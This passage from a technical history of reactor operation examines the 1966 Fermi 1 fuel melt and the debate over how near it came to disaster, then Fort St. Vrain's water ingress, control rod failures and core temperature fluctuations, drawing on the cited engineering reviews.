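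Brennan answered that the AEC had no legal authority to consider the investment, and that the company had accepted the risk of losing everything. The operating licence would require a public report from the Advisory Committee, notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and a new safety finding, which the courts could review. Even with the licence, the reactor would have to approach full power in steps. Brennan refused to assume that the AEC would exceed its powers or that all these safeguards would fail.

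Judge Burger, dissenting in the appeals court, had argued on more practical grounds that the company's 21 members, utilities and equipment manufacturers, could afford to lose the money and knew they were taking a scientific gamble. He could not believe that commissioners under oath would endanger the public to rescue them, though he conceded that in a mature commercial industry a large investment might subtly influence a licensing decision.

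That concession seems to support the opposite conclusion. The AEC had more reason to want Fermi 1 to succeed than the regulator of a mature industry would have, because Congress had told it to help create the industry. Burger and Brennan were right that the company had fair warning. Industry witnesses, including one for the group that planned Fermi 1, had complained to Congress in 1954 that a firm might build a reactor and then be refused a licence, and Congress had not removed that risk. But warning investors does little to stop regulators' own hopes for a project from biasing their decisions.

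The decision to license the plant does not settle the argument, because an agency swayed by the money would have licensed it, and so would an impartial one that found the new data convincing. The Advisory Committee gave specific technical reasons for changing its mind, and the first licence allowed only 1 MW. These facts are some evidence of a real review, but they do not rule out a subtler influence.

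The courts also considered the general type of reactor, whereas the 1966 accident began with one detail of the design, a zirconium liner added in 1959. The AEC had defended its decision by saying that many features of a reactor remain to be designed after construction begins, and the liner was one of them. A full safety finding in 1956 would have covered a design without the liner, so the unions' rule could have prevented the fuel melt only if it had also required the owners to reopen the review for later changes. A remote prototype could have exposed the fault only if it had the same liner.

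### Would the melting have spread?

The blocked inlets could have endangered Detroit only if melting had spread through much of the core and the molten fuel had collected in a denser shape that became critical violently enough to explode. The explosion would also have had to break the containment building, and the wind would have had to blow towards the city.

Fermi 1 is itself the best evidence on the first step. *LMFBR Operational and Experimental In-Core Local-Fault Experience, Primarily with Oxide Fuel Elements* (Warinner, 1980), an Argonne review of fuel failures in sodium-cooled reactors, gives the power as about 34 MW, close to Tashimo's 31 MW. Two subassemblies next to the melted ones deformed without melting. The operators stopped raising the power but did not scram the reactor at once. A later analysis suggested that the melted fuel made a hole in its steel casing and was then cooled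 by sodium flowing through the hole. If so, the hole helped to stop the damage, although it could have spread it instead.

Warinner cautions that the power was low. However, a rough heat balance indicates that even at the licensed 200 MW, extra heat would not have been enough to spread the melting, as long as the neighbouring subassemblies kept their flow. The calculation assumes that all the heat from a melted subassembly passes evenly into the four neighbours that share its sides, so that each carries away a quarter more heat than usual. With the pumps at full flow, the sodium in those neighbours would warm by 33°F instead of 26°F at 31 MW, and by about 208°F instead of 167°F at 200 MW. At the higher power it would leave at roughly 760°F, far below its boiling point of 1,620°F.

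The damage at Fermi 1 might have spread further. Molten fuel can break into the next channel, solidify and block it, and a large enough sheet of loose metal can cover several coolant inlets at once. The 1959 accident at the Sodium Reactor Experiment in California shows how a single cause can damage many assemblies. Oil leaked into the sodium and fouled the fuel channels. Operators kept restarting the reactor despite months of strange readings, and the cladding melted in 10 of its 43 fuel assemblies. One expert thought that boiling in one channel might have raised the reactivity and so overheated others. That reactor used a graphite moderator, and losing sodium from such a core can raise the reactivity. In a small fast core like Fermi 1's, losing sodium tends to lower the reactivity because more neutrons escape.

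In most later experiments, damage stayed local. Before dismantling Britain's Dounreay fast reactor, its staff put a flat blockage into a fuel bundle, and researchers at Mol in Belgium tested other blocked bundles. Warinner concludes that the reactor could tolerate such blockages without damage beyond the subassembly. In a 19-pin bundle from the Soviet BR-5 reactor, the central pin split along its whole length, but no other pin failed. In a 60-pin bundle at Dounreay, 90% of the fuel failed, but the bundle kept its shape. In some smaller Dounreay tests, however, one failed pin may have caused its neighbours to fail.

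Most of these tests used oxide fuel, and many involved leaking pins rather than melted ones. None reproduced Fermi 1's combination of metal fuel and almost no coolant flow. Warinner, who worked on breeder safety and wanted the technology to succeed, still wrote that it would remain in question whether a subassembly would always contain such damage until there had been many years of operation. On this evidence, damage was unlikely to spread widely at the power Fermi 1 had reached that day. The evidence is less conclusive for a larger blockage at 200 MW.

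### Could the fuel have become critical again?

The zirconium liner was meant to prevent the second step, the collecting of molten fuel. Evidence on how molten metal fuel behaves came from the EBR-I core. *The EBR-I Meltdown* (Kittel, Novick and Buchanan, 1957) reports that 40 to 50% of that core had melted. This was far more than at Fermi 1. Molten fuel had moved five inches up and three inches down, then hardened into three zones of differing porosity, with densities from 2.5 to 15.4 grams per cubic centimetre, compared with about 19 for solid uranium. Experiments suggested that trapped coolant had boiled and made the fuel porous.

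The fuel had not run together into a solid lump. This is only partly reassuring, because the densest zone may still have been denser than the original mixture of fuel and coolant. At Fermi 1, the melted fuel spread sideways and slumped slightly, and the unusual position of the control rods indicates that the core lost reactivity overall.

A second criticality would have needed much more fuel than the amount that melted. For a core of a given shape and composition, the mass needed for criticality varies with the inverse square of the density. If, for illustration, fuel took up a quarter of Fermi 1's core by volume, packing it solid would make it four times as dense, and one-sixteenth of it could then become critical. That is between six and seven of the 105 subassemblies, or about ten times as much as melted. Intact fuel nearby would reduce the amount needed, while an irregular shape, trapped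 gas or steel mixed into the fuel would increase it.

A critical mass does not necessarily explode. The violence depends on how much reactivity the moving fuel adds, and how fast, before heat drives it apart. In a fast reactor the time between generations of prompt neutrons is about a hundredth of what it was in SL-1, so power can rise faster for the same reactivity. But Simpson does not consider this a major factor in the potential for an excursion. The bigger concern is how much reactivity a collapse could add. A large addition would require all or a large part of the core to fall together.

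### The building and what it held

Fermi 1's steel containment could withstand an explosion equal to 1,000 pounds (454 kg) of TNT, a larger explosion than any expert witness in the licensing case thought at all likely. That is about 1,900 megawatt-seconds of energy, nearly fifteen times what the SL-1 excursion released. The sodium coolant was not under high pressure, so a broken pipe would not have filled the building with expanding steam, although burning sodium would have been a different hazard. The 1966 accident tested none of this, since nothing exploded, and the claim that the building would have held rests on calculations about hypothetical accidents.

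If the building had failed, the harm would have depended on how much radioactive material had built up in the fuel. The plant had first reached 100 MW (thermal), its highest power up to then, only 89 days before the accident. *Insuring Against Catastrophe*, a history of the debate over accident insurance, reports the AEC estimates that Commissioner Willard Libby gave Congress in May 1956. Libby thought a complete release from a 100 MW reactor would affect only its immediate vicinity. Where the population was 200 to 500 per square mile, it might kill 20 to 50 people and expose another few hundred to possibly damaging radiation. If lake covered about half the area within ten miles of Fermi 1, the population density on the land there was at the lower end of that range.

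Land contamination could have reached further. Libby also considered a 10 MW reactor that had run for 100 days and released 1% of its fission products. He thought people might have to leave about half a square mile temporarily, and that 50 to 100 acres might be unusable for two years. A complete release from a 100 MW reactor would be a thousand times larger. If the affected area grew in proportion, the evacuation would cover about 500 square miles, enough for a plume to reach Detroit, about 30 miles away. But the AEC's siting method assumed that only 1% of the solid fission products would escape from a melted core. If 1% of all the fission products escaped, the same scaling would give an evacuation area of about five square miles.

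This scaling is crude, and Libby told the senators that he was not sure his figures were upper limits. In a 1957 study of a large reactor, the AEC estimated that a major accident in bad conditions could kill people up to 15 miles away and injure people about 45 miles away. Fermi 1 held less radioactive material in October 1966 than a large plant would after long operation, but some accidents that analysts could imagine could still have reached the city.

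### "We Almost Lost Detroit"

Fuller (1975) made the accident widely known in *We Almost Lost Detroit*, using it to examine the nuclear industry as a whole. Fairewinds, an advocacy group that recommends the book, says the melt could have left the Detroit region "virtually uninhabitable".

The best case for this view starts with how little anyone knew. The AEC had allowed construction near a large city while admitting that the safety of the design was unproven. One of the reactor's safety features then caused it to fail in a way that nobody had analysed. The operators had seen odd temperatures for months but shut the reactor down only after fuel had failed. Where the sheets lodged and how many inlets they covered were matters of chance. On this argument, the experts had been so wrong about how an accident would start that their assurances about its outcome deserve little trust.

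Detroit Edison, the utility that led the project, answered with its own book, *We Did Not Almost Lose Detroit*. According to the Detroit Free Press (2016), industry experts stressed that the plant's safety mechanisms had worked and that its containment could withstand far worse. Defenders can also point out that less than 1% of the fuel melted, the damage did not spread beyond the neighbouring subassemblies, nobody was hurt, and the owners repaired the reactor and ran it again. On this view, reactors have several layers of protection because designers miss some faults, and only the first layer had failed.

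The technical record supports the critics on the decision to build Fermi 1, on the missing analysis of the liner, and in disputing the claim that the safety mechanisms simply worked. The operators' manual shutdown limited the damage but came late, and the hole that probably let sodium reach the melted fuel was not part of the design.

The record does not support the title of Fuller's book, *We Almost Lost Detroit*. Nearly all of the feared sequence still had to follow, starting with melting on a much larger scale, whereas "almost" implies that little more had to go wrong. The critics' distrust of the experts is a good reason to leave wide margins when estimating how close the accident came to disaster, but it is not evidence that the rest of the sequence was close to happening.

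Detroit Edison's title is therefore accurate about 5 October 1966, but it can't be extended to every accident the plant could have had. The licence allowed more than six times the power at which the reactor was running that day, and longer operation would have left more fission products in the fuel. Nobody tested what would have happened under those conditions if a sheet had covered more of the inlets.

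## Trouble from a supporting system: water in Fort St. Vrain's helium

Fort St. Vrain's helium had to stay dry because hot graphite reacts with water, yet the machines that pumped the helium ran on water-lubricated bearings. A supply of clean helium kept the water out of the reactor. Even a brief disturbance to that supply could let water run up the shaft and into the core. In this fourth kind of gap between analysis and operation, small upsets in a supporting system spread into the reactor.

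The plant's safety analysis covered a large inflow of water. But *Fort Saint Vrain Gas Cooled Reactor Operational Experience* (Copinger and Moses, 2003), an Oak Ridge National Laboratory review for the NRC, concludes that nobody had clearly understood what small amounts of water would do over the years, and that these did more damage than any large inflow.

### Four circulators and their bearings

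The core was a stack of 1,482 graphite blocks. Helium at about 700 pounds per square inch (psi) flowed down through it and left at an average of 1,430°F (about 780°C). The helium then gave up its heat in the steam generators and reached four circulators at the bottom of the concrete reactor vessel. Each of the two loops had two circulators.

*HTGR Plant Availability and Reliability Evaluations* (1976) describes the helium circulators. It was written by Cadwallader, Hannaman and colleagues at General Atomic, the company that designed the reactor. Each circulator had a bladed wheel 27 inches (69 cm) across, which turned at 9,550 revolutions a minute and moved about 242 pounds (110 kg) of helium a second. Two turbines on the same shaft could drive this wheel. Normally a steam turbine did so, using exhaust steam from the plant's main turbine. If the steam failed, jets of water could drive the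 other turbine, a Pelton wheel, which has buckets round its rim.

Because steam drove the helium circulators, trouble in the main turbine could disrupt the helium flow. Moses (2006), in *Lessons Learned from Supporting NRC Licensing and Regulatory Activities*, explains that when operators cut power quickly, the exhaust steam became too hot for the circulators. Engineers added a water spray to cool the steam, but the spray was so hard to control that a circulator tripped (shut itself off) more often than it kept running. General Atomic had claimed that its large reactors would usually keep running if the electrical grid was lost. It based this claim on British plants that had several smaller turbines and often a separate one for the station's own needs, whereas Fort St. Vrain had a single large turbine.

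The earlier helium-cooled plant at Peach Bottom had used electric motors and oil-lubricated bearings. Oil got into that reactor, mostly from a compressor in its purification system. Burnette and Baldwin (1980), in *Primary Coolant Chemistry of the Peach Bottom and Fort St. Vrain*, estimate a steady leak of 10 to 100 kg a year, which left a carbon coating up to 0.2 mm thick on the metal surfaces. The oil caused only one shutdown. Fort St. Vrain's water bearings avoided the oil, but the water caused far more trouble.

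Pumps fed each circulator's bearings with 170 gallons (640 litres) of water a minute at 1,320 psi, nearly twice the reactor's pressure. Almost all of it left through a main drain, but about a gallon a minute leaked up the shaft towards the reactor. The buffer helium entered the narrow gap of a labyrinth seal, a set of ridges that slows leakage without touching the shaft. Some of the helium flowed up the shaft, and the rest flowed down, met the leaking water and carried it into a second drain.

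The buffer helium was designed to enter at 687 psi, with the reactor helium at 686 and the second drain at 684. A difference of only two or three psi, less than half of one per cent of the pressure on either side, kept water out of the reactor. If the drain pressure rose above that of the buffer helium and the reactor, the flow reversed. A shutdown seal could close the gap completely, but only when the shaft was still.

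The bearings could not run dry, so if a circulator lost its normal water supply, pressurised tanks injected more water until the shaft stopped. *The Analysis and Evaluation of Recent Operational Experience* (Moses and Lanning, 1985) identifies the timing of this injection as the main cause of moisture ingress. A device that protected the circulator was therefore sending water into the reactor, much as the zirconium liner at Fermi 1, also a protective feature, had blocked the coolant.

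### From a disturbed supply to a wet core

In one of three early incidents that Cadwallader and colleagues analysed, a valve controlling the pressure of the buffer helium failed open. Then the controller of a bearing-water drain valve on circulator C failed and closed the valve. The water backed up until the pressure in the drain beside the seal was an estimated 57 psi above reactor pressure, and water flowed up the shaft.

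An automatic trip should have stopped the circulator, but the protective circuit did not work because the circulators in the other loop were already shut down. The instruments showed that helium had stopped returning from the seal and that water was rising in a separator tank. While trying to fix the fault quickly, the staff kept the circulator running considerably longer than the procedures allowed, and by then a lot of water was in the reactor.

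Removing the water was slow. Burnette and Baldwin explain that it soaked into the fibrous insulation lining the vessel and condensed on the cooled steel behind it. It could leave only by diffusing back through the insulation. Beck and Pincock (2011), in *High Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactors Lessons Learned*, add that the reactor had no drain. Cadwallader and colleagues assumed in their calculations that water entered at 3 gallons a minute and that the plant could remove 3 gallons an hour, so the water from each minute of leakage would take an hour to remove.

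Heating the core drove out water, but the rules allowed less moisture in the coolant at higher temperatures. Once the helium leaving the core reached 1,200°F (649°C), water, carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide together could make up no more than 10 parts per million of the coolant. The staff therefore raised the power in steps and waited at each one for the purification system to remove the water. In July 1976, moisture fell from 240 to 70 parts per million at 2% power and was down to 25 at 11%. When the staff went to 21%, the extra heat drove out more water and the level rose to 180.

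Peach Bottom had gone from start-up to full power in about five months. Fort St. Vrain took almost eight years from first criticality to reach full power, which it did briefly in November 1981. Water was one reason for the delay, and from 1977 fluctuating core temperatures were another.

### What the tests had covered

Before installing the plant's own circulators, the builders tested them at a site in Valmont, Colorado. During acceptance tests there in early 1970, a piece of wire securing some screws broke off, travelled through the bearing water and scored the main thrust bearing. The engineers fitted a cap to hold any later fragments. They also ran the compressor wheel at up to 146% of its rated speed without finding a weakness.

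A second round of tests took place in the plant before it had nuclear fuel. In 1972 special Pelton wheels drove the circulators hard enough to heat the helium by pumping it. On 31 July, circulator D began to wobble and the staff had to stop it. When circulator A also wobbled in August, they abandoned the test. Vapour bubbles collapsing against the buckets had eaten into the metal, and repeated loading had cracked it. Engineers changed the water conditions, the nozzles and the treatment of the steel. They later also found hairline cracks in the wheels meant for nuclear operation, caused partly by abnormal running at Valmont. They replaced the cast metal with wrought metal, which resists fatigue better, and limited the wheels' speed.

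These tests found real faults in the circulator but showed much less about how it would behave when connected to the rest of the plant, where helium supplies, drains, electrical circuits and trip logic linked the circulators to one another. The fault on circulator C became serious partly because the other loop was shut down, and later an electrical fault cut the normal bearing water to two circulators at once. Testing a circulator on its own could not have reproduced either situation.

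The first significant ingress of water, which General Atomic reported in May 1973, happened while the staff were first running and adjusting the plant's supporting systems. The automatic trip had sometimes worked and interrupted their tests. Water in the pressure-sensing lines had also caused false alarms. The staff disabled the trip and disregarded the warnings, and water entered the reactor more than once.

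### Could analysis have predicted the failures?

Cadwallader and colleagues wanted to know whether a systematic reliability study, done early enough, would have prevented the circulators' troubles. They listed the ways each part could fail and drew fault trees, diagrams that trace an unwanted event back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. They then judged whether the method would have caught each of the plant's actual failures.

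| Failure | Cause | Would the method have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scored thrust bearing, 1970 | Broken wire in the bearing water | Probably |
| Circulators hard to start, 1972 | Burst filters and dirt in the bearings | Probably |
| Damaged Pelton wheels, from 1972 | Vapour bubbles and metal fatigue | Probably |
| First water ingress | Wrong seal pressures during adjustment, trip disabled | In part, but not the disabling of the trip |
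| Second water ingress | Two valve faults and a slow response | No, except perhaps through better training |
| Third water ingress | Leaking turbine valve, closed drain, wrong response | Probably |
| Ruptured seal bellows, 1974 | Excess pressure from an uncertain source | Unclear |
| Leaking shutdown seal, 1975 | Foreign material on the seal | Probably |
| Burst backup water valve, 1975 | Seal ring refitted upside down | Unlikely |
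| Second ruptured bellows, 1976 | Still unknown when the study appeared | Unclear |

They concluded that two engineers working for five years could probably have prevented nearly all the major circulator problems, for far less than the lost operating time cost. This estimate may be too optimistic. They did the study after the failures, when they already knew which faults to look for, and they concede that hindsight bias was unavoidable. Their company had also designed the machine and had an interest in showing that its faults were manageable.

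The misses are more informative because hindsight should have made them less likely. According to the paper, an analyst probably would not have expected staff to switch off the protection, and would probably have considered the second ingress too unlikely to matter because so many alarms guarded against it. In both cases the equipment could detect the water, but people did not act in time. More than half of the problems studied involved human error, which the paper considers much more common during construction and testing than in normal operation.

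The study also contains a forecast that can be checked against later experience. For the existing design, it put the expected loss from water passing the upper seal at $8,652 a year, equivalent to a little over two hours out of service at its price of $4,000 an hour. The figure was low because the study assumed that such events would be rare, about one every ten years while the plant was producing power, and that automatic protection would stop nine out of ten of those that began during shutdown. On this basis, extra training was worth paying for, but replacing the seals was not, since the work alone would cost more than $4 million in lost operation.

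The plant did far worse than estimated. Moses and Lanning record two water ingresses within 25 days, on 29 May and 22 June 1984, both after electrical faults that tripped circulators. Even if the 1976 rate applied to each of the four circulators separately, it would imply only one ingress at power every two and a half years. In late 1982, moisture already in the reactor helped prolong the search for a small steam generator leak to nearly two months, hundreds of times the yearly estimate.

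The 1976 study had identified the route the water would take, but it was wrong about how often this would happen, and it counted only the time needed to dry the reactor. Because the study was about lost output, it did not cover what the water might do to the control rods.

### What the water damaged

Engineers had known since at least the early 1960s that water vapour would attack hot graphite, and they watched for this. In 1980, Burnette and Baldwin listed three expected effects of moisture: oxidation of graphite, damage to fuel particles with broken coatings, and oxidation of metal. They found little sign of the first two and thought a thin oxide film on the metal would be beneficial. They concluded that impurities had so far not measurably affected the fuel, graphite or metal parts.

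That was probably right for the parts they had in mind. But Moses and Lanning wrote five years later that concern had concentrated "almost exclusively on graphite corrosion", while the water was also damaging other parts. It carried chlorides from various materials around the reactor and left them on metal surfaces. In August 1984 a stainless steel cable holding control rods broke, and investigators found that chlorides had cracked it. A steel bolt from a circulator had apparently the same damage. Rust also plugged several of the narrow pipes that brought clean helium to the control rod drives.

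Moisture made the instruments harder to trust. For several months in 1984, detectors in the space around circulator A repeatedly gave alarms, and the staff thought the detectors were faulty. When workers removed them for repair, water flowed out. The staff at Fermi 1 may also have mistakenly blamed their thermocouples in 1966.

By the spring of 1985, the plant had been shut down for about 28 of the previous 41 months. Moses and Lanning attribute much of this downtime to operating events and call moisture the dominant problem, but they do not say how many months it caused. Planned maintenance and electrical trouble accounted for some of the downtime.

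### The control rods that did not go in

Fort St. Vrain had 37 pairs of control rods, one for each region of the core. Motors moved them in normal operation, and in a scram they were supposed to go in without the motors' help.

On 22 February 1982, impurities in the helium passed a limit during startup, before the reactor was critical. The staff ordered a scram, but two pairs of control rods did not go in until the operators drove them in with the motors. Copinger and Moses write of two rods, while Moses and Lanning specify two pairs. The staff blamed moisture and contamination. Engineers had just finished changing the helium system to reduce the ingress, so people believed at the time that the problem would not recur.

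The larger failure began at 2:04 p.m. on 22 June 1984, with the reactor at half power. A sensor on a recently installed transformer wrongly detected a fault, as it had on 29 May, and briefly cut off an important electrical supply. Circulators A and B lost their normal bearing water. The backup water came on and disturbed the buffer helium, circulator A tripped, and moisture in the reactor rose above 100 parts per million. The operators then had trouble setting the shutdown seal.

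The operators lowered the power to 30% and kept the reactor running to dry out the helium, which the rules allowed. They apparently could not tell how much water had entered. At about 8 p.m. they began to shut the reactor down because the moisture was still high. By then so much water had reached the purification system that ice was blocking a trap cooled by liquid nitrogen. The trap was part of the only purification train available, which also supplied the dry helium that flushed the control rod drives.

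The ice also led to the scram. The protection system's limit on vessel pressure fell as the helium cooled, so the operators had to let helium out through the purification system. Ice blocked that path, and the pressure stayed too high for the temperature. The reactor scrammed at 12:29 a.m. on 23 June, at about 23% power, and six of the 37 control rod pairs did not go in.

The operators confirmed that the reactor was subcritical with the other 31 pairs inserted. They tried a second scram and then pulled the fuses for the six pairs, but neither worked. They then put the fuses back and drove the rods in with the motors, as SL-1's crew had done with its stuck rods in December 1960. This took about 20 minutes. The plant's accident analysis had found a scram time of two minutes acceptable.

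Moses and Lanning think that small corrosion particles in the drive motors' bearings probably caused both failures. The bearings had been rusting since long before 22 June, so if they are right, the water that entered that day was only part of the cause. Inspectors found rust on many of the carbon steel parts, but most of the stainless steel was clean. The housings also leaked, and investigators found that moist helium would have reached the motors even with the full flow of dry helium, so the loss of that flow that night was probably not decisive.

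The reactor shut down and nobody was hurt, but the failure was serious because moisture had disabled several rods at once and could also affect the core they were supposed to control. Water raises reactivity by slowing neutrons and cooling the core, although a large enough amount lowers it again by absorbing neutrons. Moses reports that after a major water ingress in 1974, the reactor went critical at a markedly different control rod position. An Oak Ridge reviewer warned in 1984 that, in the worst case, water might help keep the core critical after a partial scram.

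The plant's second shutdown system was a set of hoppers that could drop boron-loaded graphite balls into the core. When the staff tested a hopper in November 1984, only about half the balls came out. Moisture had drawn boron oxide out of the balls, and crystals of boric acid had stuck the remaining balls together. Water had now reached both shutdown systems, which were separate so that one could back up the other. The same reviewer concluded that both had possibly been "simultaneously in a degraded condition" while the plant was operating.

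### The 279 events

Oak Ridge followed the plant for the NRC from 1981 until it closed in 1989 and sent in 96 monthly reports. Copinger and Moses sorted the events in those reports into seven categories.

| Category | Events |
|---|---|
| Water ingress or failed moisture detection | 29 |
| Leaks of air or other gases | 2 |
| Fuel failures or anomalies | 3 |
| Cracks or failures in graphite, pipes and structures | 2 |
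| Failures of nuclear instruments | 0 |
| Human error | 47 |
| Other | 196 |
| **Total** | **279** |

Water accounts for about a tenth of the total, but Copinger and Moses call it arguably the most important safety issue at the plant. Most of the others were faults any power station might have, such as drifting instruments, leaking valves and electrical noise. Twenty-two of the 47 human errors happened during testing.

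The counts also understate the effects of the water. The February 1982 rod failure is classed as "other", and the June 1984 failure counts as one event although its investigation continued through more than 17 monthly reports. Another 29 of the "other" events were circulator trips, loop shutdowns or scrams, some of which may have started in the same supporting systems. The review leaves out the years before late 1981, which included several of the plant's worst floods.

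In the water category, Copinger and Moses count 18 cases of moisture coming out of heated materials, five detector failures, four leaking tubes and two blocked pipes. The first group also includes fresh water that entered after circulator trips. Some water came from sources other than the bearings. In November 1988 the staff removed about 1,000 gallons that had leaked from a cooling tube under the core.

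David Moses worked on this review, the 1985 paper and the 2006 lessons, so the three are not independent judgements. But their main facts come from the utility's reports to the NRC, and it had little reason to exaggerate a failed scram.

### Repairs and their results

The first remedies dealt with individual faults. After the 1972 trouble, engineers fitted finer filters and pipes to flush out dirt before it reached the bearings. After the third ingress, they added interlocks, a water-level alarm and a rule about the drain valve that had been closed.

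In February 1982, engineers made a more ambitious change, splitting the buffer helium supply into two trains. Until then, one failure could disturb several circulators at once. Moses and Lanning report that the change did not reduce the frequency or severity of the ingress. Electrical faults could still interrupt the bearing water, and the backup tanks still injected water at the wrong moment. The split removed one source of disturbance, but the balance at the seal remained just as delicate.

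After June 1984 the utility concentrated on the rods. It refurbished the drives, began maintaining them regularly, replaced the steel cables with ones made of a corrosion-resistant nickel alloy, and told operators what to do if the drives lost their dry helium. The staff also removed more than 300 gallons (1,100 litres) of water from the reactor that autumn.

The results were mixed. Copinger and Moses list no later scram in which several pairs stayed out, but they list single rods that failed to move in 1985 and 1989. In August 1989 the utility shut the plant down to repair a stuck pair, found cracks in the steam piping and never restarted it. About three-quarters of the 29 moisture events fell between 1982 and 1985, and they became less common after that. This decline does not establish that the circulators had improved, because it does not account for the hours of operation in each period,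 and a circulator has fewer chances to trip when the reactor is shut down. At least three more ingresses followed circulator trips in 1987 and 1988.

### Bearings without water

Later designers mostly chose to keep water out of the circulator bearings. Beck and Pincock, who collected lessons for a planned American gas-cooled reactor, note that none of the designs then proposed for it had water-cooled circulator bearings. They also recommend considering a drain to make water from any other source easier to remove. Even in a reactor without water-cooled bearings, a steam generator can still leak water into the helium.

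The lessons on circulators include the use of active magnetic bearings at HTR-10, a Chinese test reactor that first went critical in 2000. Electromagnets hold the shaft in place without touching it, and a control system constantly adjusts their pull. These bearings need no liquid, so a failed one cannot leak water into the core.

Magnetic bearings need reliable electricity and control, and many of Fort St. Vrain's upsets began with electrical faults. A similar fault might still stop a circulator with magnetic bearings, but it would not leave water in the insulation, the rod drives and the backup shutdown system. HTR-10 produces only 10 MW of heat, compared with Fort St. Vrain's 842 MW, so it is too small to test how such bearings hold up over years in a power station. That evidence has to come from a full-size plant such as the HTR-PM, HTR-10's larger Chinese successor.

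## Behaviour that appeared only at higher power: Fort St. Vrain's core temperatures

On 31 October 1977 the staff at Fort St. Vrain were raising the reactor towards 60% power when the helium leaving different parts of the core began to warm and cool in cycles. They had not seen this at lower power, although the reactor had first gone critical almost four years earlier. This is the fifth kind of gap between analysis and operation, an effect that does not appear in smaller plants or low-power tests. The fluctuations depended on how hard the helium pushed on a large core of loosely fitted graphite blocks. The staff later saw them at between 30 and 70% power, and did not show that the plant could reach 100% without them until November 1981.

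### What Peach Bottom had shown

The plant's owner, the Public Service Company of Colorado, had waited for evidence from the smaller helium-cooled plant at Peach Bottom. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Fort St. Vrain in Pictures*, the final go-ahead depended on a nine-month review of Peach Bottom at full power, which began in June 1967. The AEC issued Fort St. Vrain's construction permit in September 1968.

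Peach Bottom and Fort St. Vrain both used small particles of uranium and thorium, coated to hold in the fission products. Beck and Pincock write that the single carbon layer on Peach Bottom's first fuel failed, so radioactivity kept rising as the reactor ran. The operators changed to particles with an extra inner layer to absorb the recoil of fission fragments. Designers later added silicon carbide, which led to the four-layer coating at Fort St. Vrain.

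But the core that held this fuel was new, as were the vessel and the circulators.

| | Peach Bottom 1 | Fort St. Vrain |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical output | 40 MW | 330 MW |
| Heat output | 115 MW | 842 MW |
| Helium flow | 60 kg a second | About 440 kg a second |
| Helium pressure | About 330 psi | About 700 psi |
| Reactor vessel | Steel | Prestressed concrete |
| Fuel elements | Long, ring-shaped, with a graphite spine | Stacked hexagonal graphite blocks |
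| Circulators | Electric motors, oil-lubricated bearings | Steam and water turbines, water-lubricated bearings |

Dividing each plant's heat output by its power density gives a core volume of about 14 cubic metres at Peach Bottom and 134 at Fort St. Vrain. General Atomic had studied the flow through Peach Bottom's core by drawing air through a transparent half-scale model with dummy fuel elements. Peach Bottom's fuel was not stacked, so the model could not show how stacks of separate blocks would behave.

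### A core that could lean

Fort St. Vrain's fuel blocks stood six high in 247 columns, each about 15½ feet (4.7 metres) tall. The designers grouped the columns into 37 regions, most with seven columns, and gave each region a valve to match its helium flow to the heat it produced. Most of the helium flowed down through the regions, but some flowed through the gaps between them. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report* (1979) explains that dowels held the columns in place at the bottom, and interlocking blocks tied each region's columns together at the top. Nothing tied one region to the next, so a region could lean slightly.

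The force that moved the regions came from the pressure drop, which is the pressure helium loses as it flows down through the core. In the later tests at around 70% power, the drop was only about 4 psi, but it acted on large surfaces. A seven-column region was roughly 42 inches (107 cm) wide, so a difference of 0.1 psi between its two sides would push on it with nearly 800 pounds of force (3.5 kilonewtons). Pressure drop rises roughly with the square of the flow, so at a quarter of the flow it is about a sixteenth as large. Tests at very low power were therefore unlikely to reveal the problem.

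### The fluctuations

*Fluctuation Events of November 4 and December 12, 1978* lists 30 fluctuation events up to 12 December 1978. The largest temperature swings came during a deliberate test on 4 November. At about 3:40 a.m. the staff raised the power from 42 to 47%, briefly overshooting to 54%. Within minutes the helium entering one steam generator module was at an unexpected temperature. By 4:15 the steam temperature had begun a 60°F (33°C) rise in one module and a 120°F (67°C) fall in another. The operators began reducing power at 4:28, and the fluctuations stopped about an hour later, at 33% power.

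When the staff returned the reactor to 40% power that morning, smaller, very regular swings of about 20°F began. The staff left the regulating control rod still for half an hour, but the swings continued, so the rod's movements were not causing them.

Readings for the whole plant showed little of this because some regions cooled as others warmed, so the average barely changed. Similarly, instruments monitoring the whole reactor at Fermi 1 could hardly detect two blocked subassemblies. The *Safety Analysis Report for Instrumented Control and Orificing Assemblies* (1978) describes two assemblies with extra instruments that the Fort St. Vrain staff planned to install to learn more.

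Thermocouples for single regions could also give misleading readings. Each sat inside a graphite tube, and cooler helium from the gaps could leak in, so a reading might change only because the leak had changed. Analysts concluded that the swings of 4 November were real. They thought helium was probably leaking into some regions near the top and changing the flow through them.

The most likely explanation is that the push of the helium and the expansion and contraction of the graphite together moved regions of the core back and forth. When a region leans, the gap on one side widens and the other narrows. More cool helium flows down the wider gap, so the graphite there contracts and the columns bend. This changes the gaps and pressures again, so the region can move back and the cycle can repeat. Beck and Pincock report that plant tests, scale models and inspections of the core supported this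 account. The nuclear reaction responded to the fluctuations but did not cause them. In 1979 the NRC still said that nobody fully understood the cause, which was reasonable because most of the evidence for the movement was indirect.

### Running below the threshold

The staff kept the plant running without a complete explanation. They worked out the combinations of pressure drop and flow at which fluctuations began, drew a threshold line, and stayed below it. But the line was based on past events, so a fluctuation could still start below it, and on 12 December 1978 a small one did, in the north-west quarter of the core at 67% power. It stopped when the operators reduced power by 2%, and the staff then lowered the line.

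The November test had also exceeded the 60°F limit on steam temperature swings, which required the plant to suspend the tests and report to the NRC. The plant's evaluation proposed raising the limit to 150°F. Relaxing a limit just after a test has exceeded it is generally poor practice, but the staff kept 60°F as a working limit for the tests and improved the instruments. Beck and Pincock count 37 events, lasting about 100 hours in total.

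The plant was already limited to 70% power when the fluctuations appeared. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (1982) dates the limit to March 1977, eight months earlier. The owner and General Atomic had found that the operating rules did not match the accident analysis, and they accepted the limit while they resolved the mismatch.

The AEC had limited the plant to 2% power in November 1974 because of a cracked Pelton wheel on a circulator. From May 1975 the reactor was shut down for more than a year over its electrical cables and fire protection, and the NRC then allowed only 40% power. These delays help explain why an effect that needed a strong flow took so long to appear.

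### Pinning the regions together

In November 1979 the staff placed 84 steel triangles on top of the core, at the points where three regions met. Each triangle weighed about 200 pounds (90 kg) and had a pin at each corner that fitted into a hole in one of the regions. These "region constraint devices" kept the gaps at the top nearly constant, so regions could no longer lean independently.

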